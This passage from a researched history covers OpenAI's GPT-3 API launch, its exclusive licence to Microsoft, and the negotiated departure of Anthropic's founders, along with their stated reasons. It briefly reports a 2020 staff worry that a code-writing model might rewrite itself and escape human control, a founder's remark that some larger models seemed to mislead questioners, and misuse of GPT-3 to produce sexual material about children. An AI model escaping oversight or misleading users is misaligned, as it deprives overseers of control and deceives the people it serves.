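OpenAI also described a mandatory review before any customer's application could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was, because a tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject was riskier than one that did a single narrow job. OpenAI revised its announcement on 18 September, so some of these rules may have been added that summer, after the launch.

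The argument about misuse is reasonable, since OpenAI could close an account but could not recall a published model. But it conflicts with the argument about revenue, because OpenAI would earn nothing from customers its reviewers turned away. The conflict was mild while the beta was free and would get worse as sales grew.

Journalists noticed OpenAI's change of course. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described the API as a rentable version of something OpenAI had once considered too dangerous to release. This conflates two models, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 and was now renting out GPT-3, though GPT-3 was more capable. TechTalks wrote of clear signs that OpenAI was becoming at least partly a product company.

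An email Altman sent to the board in October 2022 suggests that safety was not his only consideration in deciding how to release models. He proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison, 2026, quoting exhibits in Musk's lawsuit). By then OpenAI had more than two years of experience with GPT-3 and may have decided that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, so the email is weak evidence of what Altman thought in 2020.

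### The exclusive licence

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would license GPT-3, but they described the deal differently. The headline of Scott's post for Microsoft used the phrase "exclusively license". OpenAI (2020) wrote, without using the word "exclusive", that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services". It added that the deal would not affect existing or future API users.

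InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out the tension between an exclusive licence and an API that stayed open to others. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that the company was getting unique access to GPT-3's underlying code. This presumably included the trained parameters, since the code would be of little use without them. Microsoft could therefore adapt the model and build it into its own software, while everyone else could only send requests to OpenAI's API.

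| | GPT-2 from November 2019 | GPT-3 through the API | GPT-3 under the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | Anyone | Customers OpenAI approved | Microsoft |
| What they received | The complete model | Text in reply to their requests | The underlying code |
| How OpenAI could stop misuse | It could not | By closing the account | Through whatever the contract allowed |

ETCentric's *Microsoft Inks Deal with OpenAI for Exclusive GPT-3 License* (2020) noted that Microsoft also stood to benefit from the access that remained open, because the API ran on its Azure cloud service. VentureBeat quoted Scott presenting the deal as a way to expand Azure that "democratizes AI technology". He expected people to use GPT-3 for writing, summarising long documents and translating.

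Critics thought OpenAI's deal with Microsoft went against the lab's purpose. MIT Technology Review wrote in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) that a lab meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Musk wrote on Twitter that the deal seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

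The magazine's headline overstated the case, since thousands of developers could still apply to use GPT-3. But the critics were right that only one outside company could now inspect and modify the model, and that OpenAI had moved far from its founding promise to share its patents with the world. OpenAI's safety argument for the API also did not apply to the licence. OpenAI could close an API customer's account at once, but to restrain a company that held the code, it would have had to rely on a contract with its largest investor. Still, the risk of misuse was much smaller than if OpenAI had published GPT-3, because Microsoft was a single, identifiable company with a reputation to lose.

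### Safety, research and product

Some OpenAI staff had opposed the API before it launched. Hao's book *Empire of AI* gives the fullest account of their objections. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Altman had brought from Y Combinator the belief that start-ups must aggressively outperform their competitors, and he pushed OpenAI to expand quickly. Amodei and others concerned about safety thought the company was not checking carefully enough whether its bigger models could do harm.

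The safety team was especially worried that GPT-3 was good at writing computer code. They reasoned that a program that could write effective code might rewrite its own and escape human control. GPT-3 could not have done this, because it produced text only in response to requests and nothing in the API let it change its own parameters.

The objection makes more sense if it was about precedent. If OpenAI got used to selling each model soon after training it, it might one day do the same with a model that really could improve itself. OpenAI did continue in that direction, introducing Codex, a model built to write code, with Microsoft and GitHub in 2021.

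After the launch, the safety team kept asking for tighter controls but was "largely overruled", in SuperSummary's words. OpenAI did take some precautions, including the private beta and the reviews, and Hao may give them too little weight. But they did not stop GPT-3 from generating sexual material about children in 2021 through a product made by a start-up called Latitude, which was the sort of misuse the reviews were supposed to prevent. This happened after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so it cannot have influenced their decision to leave.

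According to Hao, Altman himself sometimes argued that OpenAI should restrict its publications and the deployment of its models because the models were becoming so advanced. SuperSummary treats this argument as a convenient excuse for secrecy, whether or not Altman believed it. Altman also limited access to the company's data and worried about corporate espionage. Amodei's teams restricted access too, by using private channels.

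The dispute did not simply set researchers against product staff. OpenAI reported that many of its own teams were using the API because it let them concentrate on research instead of running a huge model across many machines. In a statement OpenAI released at the end of 2020, Mira Murati, who led the API's launch, argued that products let the company "gain experience with safe deployment". On this view, selling a model was a form of safety research, because no laboratory test would reveal everything customers might do with it. When OpenAI put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships that December, it said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Someone who thought sales were already distorting safety decisions would have wanted product and safety work kept more separate.

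The safety researchers had a further grievance, according to Hao's *Gods and Demons*. Much of what made OpenAI commercially successful, including RLHF and code generation, had begun as safety work, and many of the people most afraid of AI came to feel that Altman was twisting their work into something directly opposed to their values. An early sign of this commercial use appears in the API announcement, where OpenAI told customers they could improve the model's performance by training it on human feedback.

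But RLHF was always likely to serve both safety and commerce, because a model that does what people want is easier to control and easier to sell. Hao also counts scaling laws among the safety projects, which is harder to accept. Researchers who published a method for building more capable models had little reason to be surprised when their employer used it to make products.

### The customer list and Kanye West

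Amodei's most specific complaint about the API was about the list of beta customers. According to 龙, he asked Altman during the beta which customers OpenAI had approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. 量子位 adds that he was worried about misuse and suspected managers of bypassing the review process to speed up sales.

This mattered because OpenAI's case for the API as the safer kind of release depended on knowing who its customers were and what they were doing. If the vice president of research could not get a complete list of customers, he had reason to doubt that anyone was checking all of them.

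There are innocent explanations. Altman may have sent a list of beta customers that was accurate that day but went out of date as OpenAI approved more. OpenAI may also have kept separate lists, such as one of customers who could experiment with the model and another of those who could launch an application. Amodei probably considered these possibilities, but he was already keeping a record of occasions when he thought Altman had misled him, and he may have been quick to add another.

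The evidence is inconclusive. Both accounts summarise Roose's article, and neither includes a reply from Altman about the list. 量子位 also places the episode before Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which cannot be right because the beta began about a year after the investment. The order matters because Amodei already believed that Altman had deceived him about the merger veto when he found the second list.

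The other episode involved the rapper Kanye West. In 2020 Altman met West and suggested letting him try the GPT-3 beta, 龙 reports. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and his behaviour was causing public concern. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, thought it too risky to give him a powerful model that was still being tested, and stopped the plan. IBTimes UK also attributes the story to The Atlantic. West posted the video in mid-September, so the argument probably took place within weeks of the Microsoft licence and a few months before Clark resigned.

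Giving one celebrity an account that OpenAI could close would not have been very dangerous. Altman may have hoped for publicity, or been curious to see what a musician would do with the model. His judgement seems to have bothered Clark and his colleagues, since he was proposing a tester whom his own head of policy considered plainly unsuitable. But Clark won the argument, which is evidence that people concerned about safety could still block bad ideas, or at least small ones, in the autumn of 2020.

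### Building a model and selling it

Several of the people who left had built GPT-3, which complicates any objection they had to selling it. If the model was too dangerous to sell, perhaps they should not have built it.

Amodei does not claim that GPT-3 was too dangerous to sell. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, he rejected the idea that his group had left because they disliked commercialisation. "I was involved in commercialization," he said, adding that the disagreement was about how to do it. This is hard to reconcile with 龙's summary, which says he resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI as a betrayal of its founding promise to work without needing a financial return. He may have objected more strongly in 2020 than he remembered four years later, when his own company was selling AI models. Or he may have resented how Altman and Brockman were commercialising OpenAI, and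 others remembered this as opposition to selling anything.

Hao writes that Amodei favoured accelerating the development of AI while "throttling" its adoption. On this view, a laboratory that trains a powerful model early can study its dangers before anyone depends on it, and can decide slowly who should use it. By the same reasoning, training GPT-3 was necessary for safety research, but OpenAI could still go wrong in how fast it released the model, which customers it chose and how honest its leaders were.

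This distinction holds up for misuse, since a spammer cannot use a model that stays inside the laboratory. It holds up much less well for the danger of a race between companies. SuperSummary reports that the API and the abilities it revealed set off a rush by Google, Facebook and Chinese companies such as Huawei to develop similar models. A post on an AI risk forum, *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?*, asked whether advertising the product's success would encourage competitors to invest more. The future founders of Anthropic could reasonably say that the API made the race worse, but they had helped to start it by co-writing the paper from which those competitors could learn how OpenAI had built GPT-3 and how well it worked.

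No published document from 2020 shows any of them opposing Microsoft's exclusive licence. The charter complaint in Amodei's notes, as quoted by thezvi, concerns the 2019 merger veto. In his final weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo criticising "market companies" that put products first, though he still thought the ideal organisation would be 25% market, according to To Vima. Hagey reports no objection to the licence in the memo. He may have objected in private. Most of his notes remain unpublished, and his 2019 promise to Altman not to denigrate other people's projects would have given him a reason to keep such complaints out of company email.

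## How was the exit negotiated and carried out?

Dario Amodei was thinking about leaving OpenAI more than a year before he left. In 2019 he considered joining DeepMind, until Jared Kaplan suggested starting a company with the colleagues who cared most about safety. Under Kaplan's plan, OpenAI could have lost much of the leadership of its language-model work rather than one research director.

They did not act on it for months. Amodei asked for a promotion that autumn and got it, and many of the future founders were busy with GPT-3 until the middle of 2020. 龙, summarising Kevin Roose's article in The Atlantic, writes only that Amodei had a team of seven co-founders together in 2020. Keach Hagey's article, republished by To Vima, places this towards the end of the year, when everyone was working over video because of the pandemic. Working from home may have helped them keep the plan private.

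### A channel called BATNA

The seven set up a secret Slack channel named "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term that Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. A negotiator's BATNA is what they will do if the talks fail. They should refuse any offer worse than that, and a better BATNA lets them ask for more.

In 2019, Amodei's alternative to staying at OpenAI was a job at another lab. A year later, if he could raise the money, he could start his own company with people who had built GPT-3. Planning the company was useful even if he still hoped to stay, because each colleague who agreed to join made his threat to leave more credible.

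Before the final confrontation with Altman, the group discussed which researchers to take, where to raise money, how many GPUs they would need and what to call the company, according to 量子位's summary of the same article.

Earlier that year Altman had accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. The channel was for planning a departure, so it doesn't prove that accusation. Still, two of OpenAI's vice presidents were secretly helping to decide which of its employees to take to a new company, and that was a conflict of interest, however good their reasons for leaving were.

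### What Amodei asked for

Hagey reports that Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman.

Roose's article includes a different condition, that Amodei's safety team have a veto over new product releases. 量子位 calls this the most important of Amodei's demands. 龙 adds that Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped the request would push him into a compromise.

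The only sworn evidence about Amodei's demands comes from Ilya Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. A partial text appeared on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about the 52-page memo on Altman that he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever had written that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

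Eddy asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for something Amodei had done. Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions. He did not know exactly what they were, but his overall sense was that "they were not fair and that Sam should've rejected them outright".

| Source | What Amodei wanted | When |
|---|---|---|
| To Vima | To report directly to the board and not to work with Brockman | Late 2020 |
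| 龙 and 量子位 | A veto for the safety team over product releases, among other conditions | 2020 |
| *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* | To run all research and have Brockman fired | No date given |

The three versions are compatible, since Amodei could have made all of these demands, together or at different times. Sutskever may have been describing an earlier quarrel, but Amodei could still have been asking to run all of OpenAI's research in late 2020. The company's farewell post described him as co-leader with Sutskever, so he was not running all of it even at the end.

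The versions differ most on Brockman. Separate teams might have resolved a complaint like "I can't work with him", but not a request that Altman fire a co-founder. Altman had already arranged roughly that kind of separation when he kept Brockman off the language models. The difference may have been small in practice, though. Brockman was a director in 2019 and still was in 2023, so if Amodei had reported to the board, he would have answered partly to Brockman unless Brockman gave up his seat.

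Sutskever's testimony deserves some caution even though he gave it under oath. If Amodei had run all of OpenAI's research, Sutskever would have lost his position as its co-leader, so he had a personal reason to find the demand unfair. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Much of his memo relied on what Mira Murati had told him, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He was uncertain about the details, so his testimony is better evidence that Amodei made demands of this kind than of their exact wording.

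Altman had clear reasons not to agree to everything, since both of Amodei's structural demands would have taken decisions away from him. If Amodei reported to the board, a vice president would no longer answer to the chief executive, and a veto over releases would let him stop the company from selling its products. Altman would still have been responsible for OpenAI's finances but would have lost control over much of what determined them. Amodei, however, thought Altman had repeatedly misled him, so he put little value on a promise that only Altman could enforce.

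A compromise on the veto seems possible in hindsight. By 2023 OpenAI had a deployment safety board that reviewed some releases, and Sutskever's memo covers a dispute about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through it. Altman could have offered a similar board in 2020, with members from outside Amodei's team. But that board would have done nothing about Brockman, and Amodei might not have trusted Altman to respect its decisions.

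Altman's answer is also uncertain. 量子位 writes that OpenAI did not accept the veto and the talks collapsed, while Sutskever complained that Altman would not say yes or no. Altman may have avoided answering for some time before it became clear that he would not agree. That would resemble his behaviour in 2018, when he gave Amodei a different assurance about who would run OpenAI from the one he gave Brockman and Sutskever.

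### A director married to one of the leavers

Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was an OpenAI director in 2019. If he was still on the board when Dario asked to report to it, Dario was asking for his brother-in-law to be one of his supervisors.

Karnofsky would have had only one of several votes. He had joined the board as the head of a philanthropy, and he had been concerned about AI risk since before this dispute. Dario may simply have wanted supervisors who had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and no stake in the company's sales. But Altman already suspected the siblings of using the board against him, and he was unlikely to consider the board neutral while Karnofsky sat on it.

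After the group decided to leave, it chose Daniela to lead the exit negotiations with the lawyers, which made the conflict of interest more direct. As a sitting director, Karnofsky would have owed loyalty to OpenAI while his wife bargained against it. Directors in that position usually stay out of the discussions and see none of the confidential papers, but neither Hagey nor the two summaries of Roose's article mention whether Karnofsky did this.

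They also do not say when he left the board. He had left by autumn 2023, when the independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. OpenAI's lawyers still raised the family connection two years later, when Eddy had Sutskever confirm the marriage and asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation linked to Karnofsky.

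### The Divorce

The participants compared the separation to a divorce, but the two summaries of Roose's article differ on what "The Divorce" referred to. According to 量子位, it was the group's code name for its negotiation with OpenAI. 龙 uses it for the terms the group's lawyers worked out after Altman refused the conditions for staying.

The timing affects how seriously one takes Amodei's conditions for staying. If the group was already talking about a divorce when he gave them to Altman, the seven probably expected to leave and may have wanted to. If they only called it a divorce afterwards, the name just described what they were doing. "BATNA" fits the second possibility better because it means a fallback. Both summaries condense the same article, so the difference between them may come from the retelling.

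According to 龙, the two sides agreed that the departing researchers would have a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted, and in return would not poach anyone for the following year. The deal also let them take some internal research documents, and both sides signed an agreement not to disparage each other in public.

The recruiting terms suited the departing researchers because they could approach colleagues openly without fear of being sued. OpenAI could not have forced those colleagues to stay, since California law generally prevents employers from banning staff from joining a competitor. But it could get an end to the losses after a few weeks. Its managers would then know who was left to train the next model and would have a year to rebuild their teams.

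The short window probably also helped OpenAI because undecided employees had to choose while the new company had no computers, product or settled name. A researcher who waited to see whether it survived would miss the chance to be recruited. 量子位 describes the one-year ban as covering active recruitment, so somebody who approached the company unprompted might still have been able to join. The timing also fits the later exits of Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, who seem to have left in January and February.

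More surprisingly, OpenAI let the group take research documents. But it had already published much of the founders' best-known work, including the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, and they would remember much of the rest. By allowing them certain documents, OpenAI could clearly rule out everything else, most importantly GPT-3's parameters and training code. OpenAI also understood that the new project would focus more on research than on products, and it would probably have been less generous to a company that planned to sell a chatbot.

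Both sides had practical reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI had just begun selling its first product, and Altman would negotiate another investment from Microsoft within a few months. Investors and customers would have worried if the researcher who led the work on GPT-3 had called the chief executive untrustworthy. The departing researchers needed money and staff, and OpenAI's managers could have told prospective backers that Amodei was difficult to work with and wanted power.

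The non-disparagement agreement is harder to reconcile with what Amodei believed. He thought AGI might arrive soon and that Altman should not control it. If he was right, governments and the public had a strong interest in hearing his reasons. He nevertheless signed away his right to give them. He may have judged that an accusation nobody could check would achieve less than building a well-funded laboratory and running it differently. He may also have needed the other three terms badly enough to accept this one.

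The agreement makes the polite public statements of 2020 and 2021 almost useless as evidence of how serious the quarrel was. Amodei had promised not to criticise OpenAI, and he kept that promise when he announced Anthropic's first funding in May 2021. OpenAI's silence about his conduct is equally weak evidence.

### The December staff meeting

OpenAI's employees learned of the departures at a company-wide video meeting in December 2020. Altman opened it as usual with news about research, 龙 writes, and then handed over to Amodei. Amodei calmly announced that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety.

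People filled the chat with shocked emojis and exclamation marks. They wanted to know who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be. Jack Clark, the head of policy, typed "I love you all". OpenAI then removed all seven departing employees from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

The evidence for this meeting is stronger than for most of the story because OpenAI's whole staff could watch it, while very few people witnessed most of what passed between Altman and Amodei. But only the seven could see their own screens go dark, so that detail must come from them or from people they told.

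量子位 treats the lockout as heartless, and it must have felt that way to people who had worked at OpenAI for years and had no chance to answer their colleagues' questions. But companies commonly cut off senior employees who leave to start a rival, and these seven had access to some of OpenAI's most valuable research. The agreement also allowed them only some of the company's documents, a limit OpenAI could hardly enforce while they could still open the rest. Someone must have prepared the lockout in advance, which is unsurprising because both sides had already negotiated the departure.

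A few hours later the founders held their first video call as a separate group and toasted each other. According to 龙, they laughed more happily than they had in months. They had planned to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about sparrows who look for an owl to help them without first working out how to control it. Someone else owned the domain name, so they settled on Anthropic.

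### OpenAI's announcement

On 29 December, in a post titled "Organizational update from OpenAI", the company publicly announced that Amodei "is leaving", although he had lost access to his email earlier that month. OpenAI said it supported the move. Altman thanked Amodei, wished "him and his co-founders" well, and added, "We look forward to a collaborative relationship with them for years to come."

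OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks to the staff meeting. He had thanked Altman and everyone else, said he was proud of their work together, and predicted a great future for OpenAI. He added that they all shared "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence", so everyone in the field had to cooperate to make sure things went well.

Amodei's statement is poor evidence that he left on good terms, because he had negotiated a promise not to disparage the company and OpenAI chose which of his words to publish. He may still have meant all of it. He had spent more than four years at OpenAI and was leaving friends behind, and a person can share a goal with others while distrusting how they pursue it.

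OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for the departures. It did not mention Dario Amodei's conditions, the separation agreement, Microsoft or any disagreement. It also did not say that Daniela Amodei, the vice president responsible for safety and policy, was leaving. The only hint of a dispute was its statement that the new project would probably involve less product development and more research.

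In 龙's account of the meeting, Amodei said that the new organisation would focus on safety. OpenAI did not describe the project that way in its post. It mentioned safety as a goal that Amodei shared and as one of its own strengths, and quoted Altman as saying that the company's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had "never been stronger". Altman had some basis for this, because most of OpenAI's full-time alignment researchers were still there. But the post did not mention that anyone had questioned OpenAI's commitment to safety.

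## What reasons have the people who left given?

At first, outsiders could only guess why the group had left OpenAI. According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted by NeuronFeed, most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons". The founders have since given several explanations, which range from placing no blame on OpenAI's leaders to more or less calling them dishonest.

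### Market companies and public-good companies

Dario Amodei wrote the earliest known explanation in a long memo during his final weeks at OpenAI. According to To Vima, he divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, in which he included OpenAI, expect to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

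Economists use "public good" for something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, such as clean air. Amodei may only have meant the phrase in its everyday sense, but the economic sense makes his argument stronger. A business that will pay for a model that writes good advertising copy has little reason to pay for research that makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, because it gets the same protection if somebody else pays. A company that does the work its customers pay for will therefore do too little of this research, even if everyone there is honest and well-meaning.

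The 25% is a significant concession. Amodei wanted a company that sold products, presumably because he knew how much GPT-3 cost to train. OpenAI's leaders could fairly have replied that they also combined products with safety research, so the dispute was about proportions. Hagey does not report what the percentages measured, which matters a lot because a company could put three-quarters of its staff on safety and still let the sales team decide when to release a model.

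The memo is valuable evidence because Amodei wrote it before Anthropic had customers or a brand. However, he was already planning the company and would soon be recruiting for it, so he may have intended the memo partly as a pitch. In the passages Hagey describes, he criticised a type of company and did not accuse anyone of lying.

### A bet on scaling and safety

The siblings gave a much longer explanation in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela said the seven founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed on a coherent vision. Dario called the bet "scaling plus safety". He said they had already been making it inside OpenAI and eventually concluded that it would be great to have an organisation that "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind".

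The founders bet that larger models were a big part of the path to AGI, so safety researchers needed to work on large models. Dario compared the models to a computing cluster, which a laboratory has to build before it can start on the questions it cares about. To show why size mattered, Daniela said that a small model may give incoherent answers when someone repeatedly asks it the same question. Some larger models, she said, seemed to have learned to mislead people, though not on purpose, and a questioner could catch them only by asking in a different way. Dario added that very powerful models might change as suddenly as language models had when they became large enough to do arithmetic.

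If new dangers appear only in larger models, a safety group that cannot train such models will always be studying older problems. At OpenAI, Anthropic's founders had to share computers and the leaders' attention with other research teams and, from 2020, with a commercial product. In their own company, they could direct all hiring and computing towards one research programme.

This is a good argument for founding a safety laboratory that trains large models, but a weaker one for leaving OpenAI, which was already scaling up language models faster than almost anyone and had a full-time alignment team. As vice president of research, Dario was better placed than almost any other researcher to pursue the bet at OpenAI. Neither sibling criticised OpenAI's leaders when explaining why they founded Anthropic, so listeners would not have learned what stopped them from pursuing it there.

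Dario gave a shorter version to the journalist Jeremy Kahn at a Fortune conference in July 2023. He said his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI (Fortune, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023). One was that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end. The other was that scaling was not enough, because more compute does not give a model the right values. He added that they "really trusted each other and wanted to work together". Fortune introduced this answer as an account of his "concerns with OpenAI", but the only concern he expressed in it was that most of his colleagues had been less convinced of the two beliefs.

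OpenAI's leaders also believed in scaling, so that belief can't have divided the company very deeply. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that OpenAI had been "getting on board with" the idea. He also said that the importance of safety "had always been part of OpenAI's messaging".

He seems to have chosen the word "messaging" deliberately, because he went on to ask how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". By this account, OpenAI's leaders professed both beliefs that he had described to Fortune as setting his group apart, but he doubted that they meant the one about safety.

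### Leaving instead of arguing

Amodei also gave Fridman a reason for leaving that would apply at almost any company. He denied that his group had left over the Microsoft deal or commercialisation as such, and said it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. He said people with their own vision should leave with colleagues they trust and run a "clean experiment". If the new company behaves better than its rivals and still attracts staff and customers, he argued, the rivals will start to copy it. He called this a "race to the top" and said it does not matter who wins, as long as companies keep copying each other's good practices.

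Amodei was answering the obvious objection that someone worried about OpenAI would have more influence over it from the inside. A chief executive can easily overrule an employee, but it is harder to ignore a competitor who is hiring away your researchers by promising them a more careful laboratory. As an example, he said that when Anthropic published its policy on testing models for dangerous abilities, people at other companies pushed their employers to adopt something similar.

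The argument works only if the new company stays competitive, which means building models about as powerful as the models it worries about. Its rivals may then copy its speed as well as its caution. The experiment was also never very clean, because the two companies compete for the same researchers, chips and customers, and what one does changes how the other behaves.

Amodei had not always followed this advice. He argued inside OpenAI for more than four years and was still trying to negotiate better terms shortly before he left. He may have concluded from that experience that arguing was unproductive.

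In the same interview he called questions of who trusts whom "profoundly uninteresting", though trust later became the main subject of his explanation. People who disagree with a company's leaders might think those leaders are dishonest, he said, but "Who knows? Maybe you're right, maybe you're not."

### What the other founders said

A month later, in December 2024, Anthropic released a filmed conversation among seven of its co-founders. Ben Mann did not take part. The transcript has no speaker labels, but some of the speakers can be identified from what they say.

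Jared Kaplan, the only physics professor among them, said he had become convinced that AI's impact was growing very steeply. Because AI research needed so much capital, he wanted to build an institution with people he trusted. He could also have returned to his university career.

Daniela Amodei said that none of them had been eager to found a company, but they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing" at OpenAI. She had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit full of well-meaning people who seemed "a little bit of a mess", and she wanted to help it run better. Another founder recalled that after they finished GPT-3, she asked whether they had heard of "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for the everyday work of stopping people from abusing a product. She had managed teams that did this work at Stripe. Her concern for safety was at least partly a manager's practical concern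 about existing models, whereas Dario talks mostly about future ones.

One founder, apparently Tom Brown, recalled wanting to help with AI safety in 2016. He had worked at start-ups, and advisers told him either that he would need to be very good at decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, or that AI was unlikely to become very powerful soon. He joined OpenAI because people there told him an engineer could contribute to safety too.

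In the film, the founders say that their work on scaling and their concern about safety went together. They are answering a common doubt that people who spent years making GPT-3 bigger could have been very worried about safety. The scaling research began in Dario's safety team, partly because they thought good forecasts of AI's progress would make people take the risks seriously. One of them said the "whole reason" for building larger language models was that small ones were not smart enough for RLHF.

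Dario made this connection while he was still at OpenAI. In 2019 he told Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. But "whole reason" is too strong, because Hao writes that he had also come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, which was OpenAI's goal whether or not it helped with safety.

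Another founder said that GPT-3 and the scaling laws let the group see in 2020 what was coming, and that they feared reaching a "point of no return" if they did not act together soon.

One founder in the film said they were "pretty reluctant" to leave. They had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety. It gradually became a worse fit, and they trusted Dario and Daniela Amodei's judgement about that, but they were not sure the world would benefit from more AI laboratories. Even after leaving, they argued for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research. The speaker was not Kaplan or either of the Amodeis, which leaves Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

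Companies rarely publish a founder's doubts about whether the company should exist, so this account is probably sincere. It also shows that someone could care about safety and still see founding Anthropic as a risk. This founder seems to have been persuaded by confidence in the Amodeis and, later, by the practical limits on what a nonprofit could do. The founder did not give their own judgment of Altman.

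The same may be true of others. In a 2026 interview at Stanford, Daniela said that the other five founders had all reported to her, Dario or both at OpenAI (McDowell, 2026). She had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, and Brown and McCandlish had been roommates. The wish to stay with a close team therefore explains very well who left. Five people followed managers they liked and trusted, while researchers with weaker ties to the Amodeis mostly stayed, even if they worked on safety full time.

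In the film, the founders also argued that a close team is safer in itself. One said that in a dysfunctional company, some people think they have to repair damage their colleagues are causing. Another said that the research, product and safety teams in such a company each see only their own priority, so the leaders have to choose between those priorities while knowing less than any of the teams. The founders did not name OpenAI, but Altman and Dario Amodei could both have recognised it in that description.

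### Were the headlines about trust right?

Dario spoke more sharply in a July 2025 interview with the Big Technology podcast, which Lichtenberg (2025) reported on in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Without naming Altman, he said that for safety efforts to succeed, a company's leaders must be trustworthy and have sincere motives. He said anyone working for a leader who is not honest and does not really want to improve the world is "just contributing to something bad".

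On this view, good safety work under insincere leaders might be worse than none. A safety researcher makes a laboratory's models more useful and improves its reputation. Sincere leaders will use both to act more carefully, but if the leaders are insincere, the researcher has helped them build something dangerous while reassuring the public that experts are in charge.

He went further in June 2026, when Emily Chang interviewed him for Bloomberg's The Circuit. Bloomberg released an edited episode, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), on 10 June and a longer version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a week later. In both, Chang asked what he had disagreed with OpenAI about.

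He said there are many valid disagreements about safety, and his group had some with OpenAI's leaders, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". In the longer version, he added that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it was different when you felt that people's values were not what they claimed, that they were not honest, and that they were not "in it for the reasons that they say". He also mentioned "disturbing patterns of behavior". He concluded that there was no point arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

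Journalists interpreted this answer in quite different ways. Miller (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Reveals Trust Issues Behind Departure from OpenAI* that Amodei had left because he lost trust in Altman "rather than" over the safety disagreements cited before. Bloomberg titled a clip *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). Business Today reported that Amodei had left over concerns about AI safety and governance.

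Miller overlooked the word "alone", which is in both versions of the interview. Amodei said disagreements about safety were real but not enough by themselves, which does not mean they were not a reason. He also gave the lack of a shared vision as a reason, alongside the lack of trust. He did not name Altman in that answer. It is reasonable to assume he had Altman in mind, but he had also refused to work with Brockman.

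But Business Today missed a new implication. If disagreements about safety were not enough to make Amodei leave, he might have stayed at a company whose safety decisions he thought were wrong, provided he trusted the people making them. That gave anyone who believed Anthropic's founders had left purely over safety policy good reason to be surprised.

### How distrust became a safety issue

The two explanations overlap because Amodei accused OpenAI's leaders of misrepresenting their values and motives, and OpenAI's publicly stated motive had always been to build AGI safely for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's most important promises were also hard for outsiders to enforce. No customer or regulator could make it keep its promise to stop competing with a safer rival, so that promise depended on the honesty of the people who had made it.

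The quarrel over Microsoft's merger veto was partly a disagreement about safety, the kind of disagreement Amodei now says a person can live with, but he also believed that Altman had deceived him about the veto.

This reasoning risks turning almost any grievance against a chief executive into a safety issue. Some of Amodei's complaints count as safety issues even under a stricter test, because they concerned promises about safety or access to models. These include the merger veto and the undisclosed list of GPT-3 customers, assuming his account of them is right, but not his exclusion from the meeting with Barack Obama.

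### Did his reasons change?

Dario's public explanation changed. In 2022 and 2023 he talked about a research bet, in 2024 about pursuing one's own vision, and from 2025 about sincerity. He was harsher in private. In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, he wrote in a Slack post that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman", according to To Vima.

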